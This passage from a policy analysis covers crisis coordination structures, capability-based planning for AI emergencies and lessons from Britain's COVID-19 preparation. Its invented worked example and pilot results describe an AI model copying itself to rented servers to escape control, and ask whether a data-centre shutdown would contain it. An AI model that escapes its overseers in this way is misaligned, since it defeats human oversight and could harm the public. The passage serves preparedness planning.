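In an unprecedented technological crisis, many organisations would take part and their tasks would depend heavily on one another, which favours a separate body. But a developer that wants to keep its service running and a regulator that wants to switch it off agree on little and may not trust each other, which favours a strong lead organisation. Within an hour, a government can ask an existing department to lead, whereas a separate body is useful on the first day only if somebody has already set it up.

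### The arithmetic of coordination

The number of members matters because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than membership. A group of *n* organisations has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Eight organisations have 28, which is about as many as people can manage by talking to one another directly. Provan and Kenis suggest, from research on small groups, that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members. Fifty organisations have 1,225 pairs, and the 1,607 that responded to the September 11 attacks had almost 1.3 million. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the pairs. Provan and Kenis call it exponential, but quadratic growth is fast enough to support their argument.

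If one of the fifty organisations acts as a hub, the network needs only 49 links. A newcomer makes one connection instead of fifty. News from any member can reach any other in two steps. The hub sees all the reports together, so it could spot that the hospitals and the power company share a supplier.

The hub can also become a bottleneck. If each of the other 49 organisations sends one report an hour and each report takes five minutes to read, the hub has 245 minutes of reading every hour. It needs at least five people just to read the reports, and they then have to compare notes. If the hub misjudges the situation, it may mislead everyone at once. If its systems fail, no links remain, whereas a fully connected group of fifty that loses one member still has 1,176 links.

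One remedy is to add a layer, so that the coordinator deals with seven group leaders and each leader deals with six other organisations. The network still has fifty organisations and 49 links, but no organisation has to handle more than seven links. However, a message between two groups may pass through four links instead of two, and someone may delay or garble it at each step.

Members can also keep talking to each other directly. Provan and Kenis distinguish a network's governance from its operational links, such as referrals and shared information, and only governance has to go through the hub. For example, a hospital about to lose power should call the electricity company rather than the hub.

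### What to build beforehand

An expert roster is a list of specialists from different fields who have agreed to give advice at short notice. The OECD draft recommends clarifying the experts' liability for their advice, and says that trust in them takes time to build. A computer scientist might hesitate to recommend switching off a hospital's software if patients' families could sue over the result. Britain's scientific advisory group, SAGE, can form subgroups and commission new research, and in complex emergencies it can see intelligence material. Its papers for ministers set out the technical options with their advantages and drawbacks. The OECD also recommends a roster of civil servants whom the government has trained to lead in a crisis.

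Liaison staff represent one organisation in another's meetings and explain each organisation to the other. In England, a liaison officer, normally from the local government ministry, joins the group that coordinates a local emergency, according to the UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), which describes how central government manages crises.

Members also need secure channels. The operations room of Italy's civil protection department can connect securely to regional authorities and infrastructure operators. In a cyber or AI crisis, members' ordinary email may have failed or an intruder may be reading it, so they should set up and test an alternative in advance.

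In a mutual-aid agreement, organisations promise to lend each other staff or equipment. Fire brigades, police forces and utility companies already use such agreements to work in neighbouring regions. AI developers could in principle lend each other engineers in the same way, although a company might not want a competitor's staff looking at its systems.

Joint exercises test whether people can work together on an unfamiliar problem. Germany holds a national one every two years for ministries, relief organisations, scientific institutions and infrastructure operators. The full cycle takes 16 to 18 months, beginning with tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through the scenario in their normal workplaces, and continuing with realistic simulations. Observers and participants then assess which capabilities need strengthening. A 2009 Swiss exercise on a long power failure led the office responsible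 for essential supplies to re-examine its emergency planning for one. An exercise for leaders can therefore also improve an ordinary plan, so the two kinds of exercise overlap more than the OECD's comparison implies.

*Building Transboundary Crisis Management Capacities*, an article in the London School of Economics magazine Risk & Regulation, advises the European Union to invest in training for specific tasks rather than in large exercises. These tasks include detecting a crisis, working out what is happening and coordinating the response. Frequent small sessions also make it easier to keep contacts current, because officials and company staff change jobs and many of the people who met at a large exercise may have left two years later.

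### Britain's Amber Book

The Amber Book applies to every type of crisis, and its arrangements have three tiers. Local services handle most emergencies by themselves. When an emergency needs national coordination, the lead department for that risk provides it. For example, the Treasury leads on disruption to critical financial services. The most serious crises go to COBR, a committee of ministers or officials named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the government's response. One guiding threshold for COBR is a rare or unique event that differs substantially from existing planning assumptions, so novelty is itself a reason to move up a tier. When in doubt, officials should generally activate COBR and stand it down later if they don't need it.

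COBR has no fixed membership. The chair invites whoever the event requires, and those who attend must have the authority to commit their department's resources at short notice. The chair is supposed to act for the government as a whole, even when their own department is involved. Decisions made at a ministerial meeting bind all ministers. A long crisis can pass to a pair of Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, as happened with COVID-19.

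Departments send reports and data to a National Situation Centre, which helps produce a single account of events, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. Early in the response, the Cabinet Office leads a process called crisis framing. Decision-makers confirm which national interests are at stake, what they want to achieve, who is responsible for what and which capabilities they need. They can repeat the process as the situation changes, and replace the official in charge if the crisis turns out to be of a different kind.

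The book also has default rules for when it is unclear who should lead. For instance, a fuel shortage might turn into public disorder and so move from one department's area of responsibility into another's. In such cases, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until the Prime Minister's Office chooses a lead department. If it is unclear which senior official should run the response, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, runs it until appointing someone.

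These rules partly fill a gap in Britain's risk register. The government does not assign a lead department to each chronic risk, so a sudden AI failure might begin with no department clearly responsible for it. Under the Amber Book, the response would still have a coordinator on the first day. But the coordinator might know little about AI, and would depend on SAGE and on whatever contacts departments had already made with the developers.

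The British system mixes two of the forms Provan and Kenis describe. The lead department is a lead organisation, and the Cabinet Office acts much like a separate coordinating body. The system is also layered, since departments gather reports from their own agencies and sectors before passing them on. But it has more authority than a pure network, because ministers can commit every department to a decision and the law requires local services, utilities and transport companies to cooperate and share information. A COBR decision does not bind a foreign AI company in the same way, because the company is not represented in the Cabinet.

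The Amber Book is guidance, so it describes how the government intends to work, not how well it works. The Amber Book says it reflects the lessons of the past ten years, and the Cabinet Office must review it every five years and after any novel crisis.

### Accountability, cost and secrecy

When fifty organisations take part in a decision, each can blame the others if it goes wrong. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that the public will hold leaders and organisations to account, not the network. This gives politicians a reason to take control early or to protect themselves from blame, and either can damage the cooperation a network needs.

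The British reply is to share the work but not the responsibility. A lead minister answers to Parliament for the collective response and must state clearly what the ministers at COBR have agreed. Each secretary of state answers for his or her own department. This is a good answer within government, but the book does not apply it quite consistently, because it also makes the lead department's secretary of state accountable for the collective response. That person may not be the lead minister, so after a failure Parliament could have two ministers to question about the same thing, and each could blame the other.

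Networks also take a lot of staff time to maintain. Suppose that both organisations in each pair send one person to a half-day meeting every three months. With fifty organisations, the 1,225 pairs would use 4,900 working days a year. If one organisation acted as a hub and the other 49 met only with it, the meetings would use 196. A hub therefore makes the time manageable, but managers may still resent spending it on a crisis that may never come. The effort does not guarantee results either, because responder networks often underperform or even break apart, as Bynander and Nohrstedt acknowledge in *Collaborative Crisis Management*.

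Supporters reply that members can use the same contacts for floods, strikes and other familiar problems, so the network's usefulness in ordinary years partly justifies maintaining it. This argument is convincing for departments and utilities, but less so for an AI developer, which has little to do with floods and would join mainly for the rare event.

Finally, every additional member could leak sensitive information. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent with eight members and about 40 per cent with fifty. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution, and Provan and Kenis note that competition can make network members reluctant to share information. A developer's report on how a model got around its safeguards could also help someone repeat the bypass.

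The usual remedy is to share more information with some members than with others. Britain does this with its classified risk assessment and public register. It also circulates a classified six-month forecast to departments, and the officials in charge of a response must ensure that their staff have the right security clearances. Most members can do their part without the sensitive details. A hospital told to stop using a model does not need to know how to exploit the flaw.

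Limiting who can see reports reduces the danger of leaks, but it also makes it harder to work out what is happening, because the person who could have recognised the problem may not have seen the relevant report. A government can reduce this difficulty by giving the experts on its roster security clearance in advance, but it cannot do this for specialists nobody expected to need.

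## The case for planning by capability

No government can afford every capability that might be useful in an emergency, so it needs a way to choose. Capability-based planning gives priority to those that are useful in many scenarios, such as a roster of experts or the legal power to switch off a computer service. Officials can use it without believing that any of the scenarios will happen.

Capability-based planning comes from military planning. Paul Davis of RAND defined it and singled out three features: planners treat uncertainty as fundamental, build general abilities instead of solving one well-defined problem, and work within a budget. His definition appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*. Davis warned that planning around specific scenarios often turns into a fixation on particular enemies and wars. In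 *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet applied the method seriously to AI, and make a first attempt.

### Deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how a system works, what outside forces will affect it or which outcomes matter most. Disaster Risk Gateway's glossary entry *(Deep) Uncertainty* takes this definition from a 2019 handbook. River flooding is mostly not deeply uncertain, because hydrologists have long records and broadly agree on how to interpret them. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, by contrast, differ by orders of magnitude.

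Suppose a government can fund only one of two preparations, and all the emergencies it fears would be equally harmful. A specialised preparation would prevent 90 per cent of the harm in the emergency it was designed for and 10 per cent in any other. A general one would prevent 50 per cent in every emergency. If *p* is the probability that the next emergency is the one the specialised preparation was designed for, that preparation would prevent 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) per cent of the harm on average, which is more than 50 only when *p* is above one half. If one expert puts *p* at 10 per cent, another puts it at 80, and neither can persuade the other, they will disagree about which preparation is better on average. They can still agree that the general one would prevent half the harm whichever emergency occurs.

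The argument depends on the general preparation being reasonably good. If it prevented only 15 per cent of the harm, the specialised preparation would be better on average for any *p* above about 6 per cent, and both experts would choose the specialised one.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, describes five formal methods for such choices. Mengesha and colleagues use one of them, Robust Decision Making, which tests options against many possible futures without first ranking the futures by likelihood. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) reasons similarly about national AI strategy, imagining four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse do varying amounts of damage. The ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents protects profits if the damage is mild and may determine whether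 a state can function if it is severe. A country therefore gains from building this ability without knowing which future is coming. But none of the four futures is a cataclysm, so the argument is of little help in planning for an AI system that nobody can stop.

### The American planning scenarios

The United States applied capability-based planning nationally after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In December 2003 the president directed the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to coordinate a preparedness goal covering all hazards. His Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios as the starting point. Three were natural disasters: an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The other 12 were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax, nerve gas, contaminated food and a cyber attack.

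GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how officials then listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. They judged about 300 of these critical and grouped them into 36 capabilities. The final version, DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007), has 37 capabilities and draws on a catalogue of nearly 4,800 tasks. It gives each capability an intended outcome and ways to measure it. For example, when there is an order to take shelter, responders should notify people within 15 minutes, and they should complete an evacuation with advance warning within 72 hours.

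DHS included so many attacks because the country had less experience with terrorism than with natural disasters. The council left out floods and industrial accidents because it thought responders already had well-tested ways of dealing with them, or that another scenario covered the same capabilities. This is a sensible way to prepare for unfamiliar events, but some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios were plausible and objected to the number of attacks.

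Mengesha and colleagues argue that the choice of scenarios skewed the list, but the auditors' figures suggest that the effect was limited. In the 2005 draft, 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of hazard, and DHS officials found that responders would need to perform about 80 per cent of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that the response at the Pentagon on September 11 combined the familiar routines for a plane crash, a burning building, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. This is encouraging for the method, because a lopsided set of scenarios can still produce a fairly general list.

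The skew was much clearer in prevention, where all five of the draft's capabilities concerned terrorism. They included analysing intelligence and detecting dangerous materials. None addressed industrial accidents, although safety rules and inspections can prevent many of them. Regulators already did some of this work, but the omission matters because technological harms often begin as accidents.

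DHS funding was also skewed, with state and local governments receiving $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Local responders told the auditors that this emphasis was too heavy. Congress and the president had both ordered a special emphasis on terrorism, so the scenarios were not the main cause. DHS agreed to shift its focus towards all hazards only in 2005, after responders complained (Nextgov, *First responders criticize fed priorities*, 2005), a few months before Hurricane Katrina.

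Planners could also write a scenario and still miss capabilities it called for. When the government replaced the list in 2011, FEMA's *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched the old entries to the new ones. The new capabilities for cybersecurity, housing, and health and social services had no match in the 2007 list, even though the 15 scenarios included a cyber attack, as well as a hurricane and an earthquake, both of which destroy homes. This was partly because the 2007 list dealt mainly with response and immediate recovery. The scenarios also left out some threats. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, points out that none of them involved a hostile state.

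The scenarios also became outdated. Mengesha and colleagues say that a fixed set from the mid-2000s was still shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Their warning is reasonable, but the example is weaker than it sounds because the list lasted only four years in its final form. The Congressional Research Service reports that its replacement relied less on scenarios and more on a classified assessment of national risks. The obvious remedy for outdated scenarios is to rebuild the set, as officials did for a national assessment in 2019. They started with 59 threats and hazards, chose nine scenarios and set 22 measurable targets, according to FEMA (2020), the federal emergency agency.

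American policy has since moved partly in the other direction. A 2025 executive order directed officials to revise critical infrastructure policies to shift from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *7 Takeaways from Trump's Disaster Preparedness Executive Order*. The auditors had asked for something similar in 2005. They could not see how DHS would decide which gaps to close first, since the council had chosen its scenarios without regard to probability, and they wanted DHS to weigh likelihood as well as consequences. Any capability planner who gives up probabilities needs another way to set these priorities.

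### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

Britain tests its capabilities against the worst cases its risk assessors have already written. The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team, supported by the Government Office for Science, looked for faults in the results. The Cabinet Office reported in July that the government was addressing the "systemic findings", but it did not say what they were because the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities were weak.

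Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register classes AI as a chronic risk. But if officials measure capabilities only against existing worst cases, they have no reason to ask whether anyone could shut down a data centre until someone writes a scenario that requires it. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the register's method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027. Having several scenarios would make it easier to add AI cases, though the Cabinet Office has not said it will add any.

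### A capability matrix for AI

Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, aimed to supply the missing scenarios and a way to choose between the resulting capabilities. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological harm, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Within each class they vary three features, which they call axes, each with two possible values.

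| Class | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | whether few or many have access to the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Power concentration | whether someone intends the outcome; whether they have authority to use the AI for this purpose; whether a human must approve the decisive action |
| Biological harm | intent; authority; access |
| Cyber attack | intent; access; human approval |

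Three axes with two values each give 8 combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The library contains 28 scenarios by the paper's main count, although one of its figures uses 29. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.

Declaring the axes in advance makes it harder to fill the library with variations on one threat. A planner worried about bioterrorism might otherwise write eight deliberate attacks, but this method makes them also look for an accident in an authorised laboratory. The axes are still a choice, however, and the team picked the four classes for their severity, so the stray visa applications of 2026 would probably not have made it into the library.

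The team then lists 65 capabilities. Each combines an action with something to act on, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. Raters assess each capability in each scenario by five criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (*A*) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable (*D*) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
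| Necessary (*N*) | Would the response fail without it, for want of a substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (*E*) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities (*X*) | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

If a capability does not apply, the raters leave the other criteria blank. Each scenario also has a severity, *S*, which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence. In a similar but smaller American project, von Winterfeldt and Mayank had earlier assessed all 37 capabilities on the 2007 list against one scenario, a bomb attack (*A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities*).

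Timing affects the ratings, because a shutdown that may work on the first day could fail a week later. Raters divide the scenario into a sequence of moments and look for the first one at which the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and side effects as if the government acted then. To judge whether the government could improvise the capability, they assume it has until delay would make the action less effective or more harmful.

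The ratings go into simple counts. For a capability *c* and scenarios *s*, two of them are:

no-regret(*c*) = |{*s* : *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2}|

insurance(*c*) = |{*s* : *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *S* ≥ 2}|

The vertical bars denote the number of scenarios in a set. The no-regret count is the number of scenarios in which a capability would help at least partly without doing severe harm. The insurance count is the number of global or existential catastrophes in which the capability would help and nothing could replace it. Neither formula includes *D*, which shows whether the government has to build the capability before the crisis.

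### A worked example

The following scenarios and ratings are invented. In the first scenario, a model copies itself to rented servers. In the second, a political faction uses AI to take over the government. In the third, terrorists release a virus they designed with AI, and in the fourth, AI agents attack a national payment network. The two capabilities are naming a lead agency and ordering a data-centre shutdown.

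| Capability | Scenario | *S* | *A* | *D* | *N* | *E* | *X* | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Escaped model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Lead agency | Takeover | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Lead agency | Virus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Lead agency | Payment attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Shutdown | Escaped model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
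| Shutdown | Takeover | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| Shutdown | Virus | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | – | no | no |
| Shutdown | Payment attack | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | no | no |

A lead agency does little against the takeover, because the faction would control the agency. It helps in the payment attack but isn't necessary, because the existing cyber agency could coordinate the response. Shutting down the data centres is useless once the virus is loose. In the takeover and the payment attack, a shutdown does severe harm, because the data centres also run hospital systems in countries that the crisis has not touched.

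Naming a lead agency has a no-regret count of 3, compared with 1 for the shutdown, and both have an insurance count of 2. A government that wants capabilities with few drawbacks should therefore start with the lead agency, while one that wants protection against catastrophes has no reason from these counts to prefer either. The insurance formula ignores side effects, so the shutdown gets credit for the takeover scenario despite the harm to foreign hospitals. The government could not improvise a shutdown in any scenario that calls for one, so it would need the legal power and the contacts beforehand.

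### Results of the pilot

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, because they ran out of working hours. With 28 scenarios, the ratings cover at most 364 of the 1,820 capability-scenario combinations. They did the rating themselves, present the results as illustrations, and say they are not firmly committed to the specific ranking.

A preliminary study compared five rules for setting priorities. One was the no-regret count, the number of cases in which a capability helps and has no downside beyond the money and effort it requires. Another was a version of the insurance count restricted to the seven existential scenarios. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a full study found the same, a government could start work on coordination before it had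 agreed on how likely each threat was or how much risk to accept.

The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis (*E* = 3). Under this rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent of the scenarios, or one in 28, while cutting off deployed AI systems rose to 32 per cent, the highest of any capability. This suggests that coordination came first under the other rules partly because they give a capability the same credit for helping a little as for stopping the crisis, which favours capabilities that are mildly useful almost everywhere. Coordination is still a sensible place to start, but a government that bought only the capabilities at the top of the no-regret list might coordinate well and still lack the means to stop a crisis.

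Preparation mattered most for loss of control and power concentration. In the pilot, the estimated gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, compared with 38 per cent for biological harm and 36 per cent for cyber attacks. Existing public health and cyber agencies could do part of the work for the last two. Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes below the existential level. The other four, needed only in existential scenarios, were the containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

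Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. If this is right, partial preparation helps much less than it seems to. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others, its chance of having them all ready is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. But "no substitute" is a strong judgement for one or two raters to make about a crisis that has never happened, and supporters of response networks would reply that the purpose of improvisation is to find substitutes. One power-concentration scenario, about winning the race to build advanced AI, had no indispensable capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem is not one for emergency responders.

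The pilot led to two inexpensive recommendations. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis, and they should check their existing contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allies, because Chatham House found that governments had built earlier response networks during crises rather than before them. Scenario planners already want lead institutions named, and supporters of networks already want contacts checked, so the matrix mainly adds a reason to do both early.

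### Guesses, hidden weights and timing

Planning by capability can replace a guess about likelihood with a guess about effectiveness. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where a state has never acted, ratings of what it could deploy and how well those measures would work are "informed guesses". But they argue that it is still easier to say what a crisis would require than how likely it is. For example, officials could work out today who would detect a model that had escaped to rented servers, which agency would take charge and what legal powers they would need.

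That is convincing for agencies and legal powers, which officials can look up. It is less convincing for effectiveness, because whether a shutdown would stop an escaped model depends on how many copies it has already made. If the raters in the invented example had assumed that the model already had copies elsewhere, they might have put *E* at 1. The shutdown's no-regret count would then fall from 1 to 0 and its insurance count from 2 to 1. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to write down their reasons before their scores, and recommend giving several raters some of the same cases to see where they disagree. Planners could also recalculate the counts with each disputed rating reversed, and trust only the rankings that do not change.

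The instruction to imagine a government acting in good faith is a fair simplification for a virus or a cyber attack, but in some power-concentration scenarios the government may be the danger. A capability such as ordering a shutdown could then help the people the plan is meant to stop. The externalities score may not reflect this risk, since it measures the harm from using a capability as intended.

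The choice of scenarios also acts as a hidden weighting. An unweighted count treats every scenario as equally important, so adding similar scenarios raises the score of whatever capabilities they call for. In the invented example, the two capabilities tie on insurance. Adding a second takeover scenario with the same ratings as the first puts the shutdown ahead by 3 to 2, while adding a second virus scenario instead puts the lead agency ahead by the same margin. The choice of the fifth scenario therefore decides the result, even though nobody has entered a probability.

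Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that explicit weights would bring back the predictions the method is meant to avoid. Their axes limit the problem because anyone can see how the team filled the library, which was not true of the 15 American scenarios. The team also repeats the counts within each class, so a reader who cares only about cyber attacks can ignore the rest. The library still leans somewhat towards rapid AI progress. When the team compared it with five possible worlds of 2030 described by the Government Office for Science, every scenario fitted at least two, but the scenarios fitted "Take-off", the world with rapid AI progress, much better than the one with slow progress. A government that expects slow progress might reasonably want a different library.

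A more practical gap is that the matrix contains no costs, although Davis's definition requires planners to choose within an economic framework. Naming a lead agency might take a few meetings, while developing the ability to contain a model on thousands of servers might take years of research. The counts rank capabilities but don't show how much to spend on each. They also cover only what a crisis would demand, so each country still has to work out which capabilities it already has. For example, a state with large data centres on its own territory can cut off computing power more easily than one that rents it from abroad.

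Finally, Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave triggers for action out of the method, although they recommend reviewing the library whenever agreed warning signs appear. Some developers have adopted "if-then commitments", which require a specified safety measure if a model has a specified dangerous ability, but their thresholds differ and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. A government would have to take its triggers from a scenario plan or write its own. It could start with the deployability ratings, which identify the capabilities that need building in advance. If a shutdown law would take two years to pass and a warning sign would give only six months' notice, the government has to start on the law without waiting for the sign.

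## Does a plan made for one crisis help in another?

Scenario planners expect a plan written for one event to be largely useful in another. A hospital that has practised for a bombing, for instance, should also cope better with a train crash. Critics expect much less of a plan to carry over. Mengesha and colleagues write that capabilities designed for one scenario "rarely generalise well", and their main example is Britain's planning for influenza before COVID-19. A plan could even do harm if a government wrongly believed it was ready because of it.

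### Britain's influenza plan

In her *Module 1 report* (2024), Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza had been at the top of the national risk register since 2008, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought Britain was among the best prepared countries in the world for a pandemic. Hallett also found that the government had only one pandemic strategy, written in 2011, and virtually abandoned it the first time a pandemic tested it.

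The strategy assumed that the disease would be influenza. Two official boards oversaw the preparations, one for health and social care in England and one for the whole of government. Their work overlapped, and both dealt only with influenza. A separate programme covered rare and dangerous infections, but officials gave too little thought to whether parts of it could help control a pandemic.

The planners also seem to have assumed that their main task would be to cope with illness rather than stop it spreading. Hallett found that the strategy did not adequately consider prevention, and that Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand in a pandemic. Emma Reed, the health department official responsible for pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. The strategy also paid too little attention to how the response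 itself would affect the economy and society, so it was of little help to ministers considering a lockdown.

Mengesha and colleagues blame a different assumption. They say the preparations failed because planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. But Hallett's comparison of past outbreaks suggests that an influenza plan should have allowed for this:

| Outbreak | Deaths worldwide | Share of cases that died | Widespread infection without symptoms |
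|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 50 million | 2.5–10% | yes |
| Influenza, 1957–59 | 1.1 million | 0.017–0.1% | yes |
| Influenza, 1968–70 | 2 million | 0.1–0.2% | yes |
| SARS, 2002–03 | 774 | 9.6% | no |
| Influenza, 2009–10 | 284,000 | 0.01–0.02% | yes |
| MERS, from 2012 | 866 | 34.3% | not at first |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | 22 million | 0.67–1.18% of infections | yes |

The comparison is rough because the figures are estimates and the one for COVID-19 counts all infections instead of diagnosed cases. But COVID-19 looks more like a bad influenza pandemic than like SARS or MERS, the two earlier coronavirus diseases that had alarmed governments. If Britain had rewritten its plan around SARS, it would have prepared for the right family of virus but might have expected most infected people to be visibly ill. The pathogen's name was therefore a poor guide to which plan would fit.

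Some of the preparation was still useful. Britain had a network of scientific advisers across its departments who could quickly pass technical information to the officials who needed it, and both the chief medical officer and the World Health Organization's chief scientist rated the system highly by international standards. The government's standing group of epidemic modellers had "influenza" in its name until 2022, when officials changed the word to "infections". The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 drew on a bill that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic. Ministers did not use the general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, so in this case a draft written for one scenario was more useful than a law meant for any emergency.

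The former chief executive of Public Health England, the agency responsible for managing dangerous outbreaks, told the inquiry that it was well prepared for the work the health department had commissioned, but not for a pandemic of this size. The agency already traced contacts, but it had not planned to do so for a whole country.

### Wrong scenario or unfinished plan

The two explanations for Britain's poor preparation call for different remedies. Planners need a wider range of scenarios if the one they used was wrong. But if the government did not carry out or pay for its plan, adding scenarios will not fix that.

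Hallett gives evidence for both, including problems that did not depend on which virus arrived. The committee of ministers that oversaw preparations for influenza and other emergencies last met in February 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. Officials did not learn enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks. Hospitals and care services were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. Northern Ireland had no functioning government between January 2017 and January 2020, so its civil servants could not start major reforms, and a recruitment freeze left them short of staff.

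NHS Providers' *Summary of Covid-19 Inquiry statement* (2025) reports that Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for resilience, also blamed years of under-investment. He had some political interest in saying so, since his party was in opposition during those years, but Hallett's findings on hospital capacity support his claim.

If a severe influenza pandemic had arrived in 2020 instead, the stockpiles would have suited the disease better. But the hospitals would have been just as full, the ministerial committee would still have been gone, and nobody would have worked out the economic consequences of closing schools and businesses. Hallett concluded that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, "let alone" the one that occurred. This suggests that neglect and poor design explain a large part of the failure, and that critics put too much weight on the choice of influenza.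 The narrow scenario probably did harm mainly in testing and tracing, because planners considering a wider range of diseases would have been more likely to ask for them.

Hallett thought it made sense for planners to give priority to influenza, which was and still is the most predictable pandemic threat, but not to the near exclusion of everything else. One expert witness said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Hallett also agreed with the experts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

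The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, supports the worry that plans create false confidence. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, and the general belief that the country was well prepared made this worse, as did "misleading assurances" from the health department. The report also cites modelling which suggests that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than it did. Nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the plan, but a government that had known it was unprepared might have moved sooner.

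### The lead department after COVID-19

The health department was the lead agency for pandemics, but the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took over coordination once the crisis began. Hallett argues that the arrangement could not have worked for an emergency of this kind, because one department cannot make decisions that belong to the others. If the health department wanted health checks at the border, it would need the Home Office to set them up. If it wanted the state to pay people to stay at home, the Treasury might reasonably object to the cost, and the health department could not overrule it.

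The government's crisis review of February 2022 had also found that the response could stall when a new kind of crisis did not clearly belong to one department. Sometimes departments were reluctant to take charge, and at other times the Cabinet Office was reluctant to let them. This is probably the clearest official evidence that the lead-department model works less well in new kinds of crisis. The model may be adequate for a flood or a rail accident, where one department has most of the knowledge and powers.

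Hallett therefore recommended abolishing the model for emergencies that affect the whole of government and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. Ministers accepted many of her other recommendations but refused this one (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In an update on its reforms, the UK Government (2025) argued that stronger central leadership should support lead departments, not replace them. It repeated the usual argument about departmental expertise and added that a second set of planners in the Cabinet Office could cause confusion about whom to contact.

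That is a good reason to keep specialists in the departments, but it does not address Hallett's point about conflicts between departments. The compromise will work only if the Cabinet Office can settle such conflicts before a crisis as well as during one. In a letter to Hallett, McFadden (2025) promised that a review of resilience would cover the Cabinet Office's stronger role in catastrophic risks and bring in more independent scrutiny.

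In 2021 the UK government replaced its influenza board with one that considers many kinds of pandemic and focuses on practical capabilities. That year it also created the UK Health Security Agency, which combines the health protection staff of Public Health England with the testing and tracing service built during the pandemic. In 2022 it added a ministerial committee on resilience, which at first did not include the health secretary. Some of the reorganisation looks cosmetic. When the Cabinet Office split its emergencies secretariat in two, the number of staff stayed about the same, and Hallett saw no substantive difference.

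She still wanted planners to use scenarios, but she recommended assessing a wider range of them instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk. She also proposed more "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and keep ready to adapt quickly to a new disease.

### A milder pandemic and a different coronavirus

The 2009 influenza pandemic tested plans in the opposite way, because countries had correctly prepared for influenza and its route of spread, but the virus was much milder than they had feared. In Britain the official death toll was 457, and the pandemic had a smaller impact than a typical influenza season.

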